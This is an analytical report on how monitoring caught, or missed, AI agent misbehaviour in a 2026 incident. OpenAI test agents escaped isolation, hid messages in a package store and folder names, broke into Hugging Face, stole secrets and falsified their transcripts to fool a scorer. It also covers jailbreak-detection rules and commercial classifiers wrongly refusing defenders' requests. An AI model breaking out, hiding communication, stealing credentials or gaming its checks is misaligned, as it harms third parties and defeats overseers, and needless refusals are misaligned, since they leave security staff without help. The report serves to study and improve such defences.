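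Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents could reach from their test environments. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

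That investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the evidence on who noticed what comes from the two companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes four occasions when its staff or monitoring tools detected something.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
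| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program looks for open services on many computers | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable | Staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests to a system that manages identities and access | Staff stopped the tests, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

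The form of the activity triggered the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, so shape features did detect the agents' misbehaviour. The first alert came two weeks before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. Staff discovered that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain that decision, but one possible reason is that a port sweep has an obvious innocent explanation during a test of hacking skills. This is another example of the semantic gap, because the alert was correct but the people who received it did not judge the activity dangerous enough to stop.

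When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents set up a new board by writing messages in folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

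The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool's sensors. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, nearly three hours later.

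A simple written rule might have worked much earlier. The agents needed Artifactory only to fetch software packages, but their shared password also let them write files to it. If no legitimate job needed to write there, a specification that permitted only fetching would have raised an alert when an agent first wrote to it on 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the break-in. This rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and OpenAI would have needed similar rules for every other service the agents could reach.

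### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an anomaly detection system in which a language model sorts the alerts. A combination of several signals revealed the break-in, but Hugging Face does not identify them or give the time of the alert. The agents first obtained data from its servers early on 11 July. Their last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their network access, so Hugging Face must have noticed the intrusion within about two and a half days.

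This is the clearest success for anomaly detection among these cases, but it came late. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them in time or raised their priority. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals only towards the end. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that alerts were slow to reach staff, although the company does not say so.

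The volume of activity was not necessarily an obvious clue. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, but 3,779 of them date from 9 July, when the agents were still escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up ways to communicate. Hugging Face could not have counted most of those at the time. Even on 11 July, the busiest day, the 7,677 actions averaged only about five a minute, which could easily go unnoticed in the traffic of a large platform.

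Timing might have been more useful. The agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. People don't act that regularly, but harmless monitoring programs do. The addresses the program contacted would not have looked suspicious, because the agents sent commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face.

The content of the traffic was also hard to read because the agents had compressed and disguised much of it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reconstructing the key. Content features therefore help a detector only if it can decode the content.

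Content classifiers also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial language models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety systems blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead. The classifiers could not distinguish an attacker's text from the same text sent by someone investigating an attack. A low average rate of false refusals can therefore hide a very high rate among security staff, who may need the model most urgently.

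### Reading the agents' actions and reasoning

Several detectors described earlier depend on an agent's trajectory, which some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify. These agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read the record to check how they had solved their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but both support collecting logs where the agent cannot reach them.

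The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. Some wrote openly about faking evidence, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those thoughts too. OpenAI was not running its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, on these tests. It says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim is plausible, but it comes from applying a system to an incident whose outcome OpenAI already knew, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. The rate matters because, under a new company rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Frequent false alarms would either interrupt a lot of research or teach staff to dismiss alerts quickly.

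OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. A long session might therefore be a reason to look more closely, but an honest agent with a hard problem would also work for a long time.

### Response time as a sign of a jailbreak

Some security products already offer rules based on form alone. Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* is a rule for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. It flags responses that take longer than 30 seconds, on the theory that complicated jailbreaks take longer to process.

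Response time depends on the length of the answer and the speed of the computer. A harmless 400-word answer takes 40 seconds at ten words a second and four seconds at a hundred. A successful jailbreak with a short answer may take only a few seconds at either speed. Splunk lists complex questions, long documents, batches of requests and overloaded computers as likely causes of false alarms.

The rule is also stricter than its description suggests, because it raises an alert only when one address sends more than 170 of these slow requests within ten minutes. A person who waits for each answer can complete at most 20 in that time, so an alert requires at least nine requests running at once. An attacker who sends a single well-designed jailbreak would not trigger it. The rule rates any case with more than 50 slow requests as "critical", so every alert gets that rating.

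Splunk labels the rule "experimental" because its researchers have not fully tested it, and leaves it turned off by default. The rule's automated tests are marked as failing. Splunk offers a shape rule for jailbreaks, but its release is not evidence that anyone has found it useful.

*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) describes a research prototype that combines similar measurements with a true anomaly detector. The prototype records prompt length, response time, entropy and other signals, including matches with suspicious keywords. Its detector is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples. The researchers trained it on 1,200 harmless interactions and added four written rules. The system caught 81% of 900 attacks with a precision of 97.1%.

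Those figures imply about 22 false alarms on the 200 harmless prompts, or 11%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.7% of alerts would be for real attacks. The attacks and the harmless prompts also came from different collections, which can inflate a score, as happened with the DARPA data. The test did not use live traffic, and the researchers call for broader validation before drawing conclusions about use at scale.

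### Attacks and figures missing from the public record

A company can report only the attacks it knows about, which can make a detector look more reliable than it is. Suppose attackers run 60 fast campaigns and 40 slow ones against a provider whose monitoring catches 90% of the fast campaigns and 10% of the slow ones. The provider would detect 54 fast campaigns and 4 slow ones. If it published every case it detected, 93% of the published campaigns would be fast, and speed would look like an excellent sign of an attack because the record would omit the 36 slow campaigns the monitoring missed.

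Companies also choose which cases to publish and how to describe them. Most of what is known about how Anthropic detected the espionage campaign comes only from Anthropic. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the same week the company published its own account, so OpenAI had legal reasons to word that account carefully.

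The Hugging Face case is better documented because OpenAI and Hugging Face both investigated it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This match supports the account of the break-in, but we can't tell from it how many other alerts either company received that month.

None of these incident accounts states how many alerts the monitoring produced or what share were real. Counts of published cases don't supply those figures either. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, links a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic to 37 labelled threat groups. That count gives some idea of how much misuse the company finds, but not how much it misses. Providers could estimate the share they miss by planting attacks, as in the experiment with coding agents, and publish the detection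 rate. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test whether its monitoring works, but has not published results from them.
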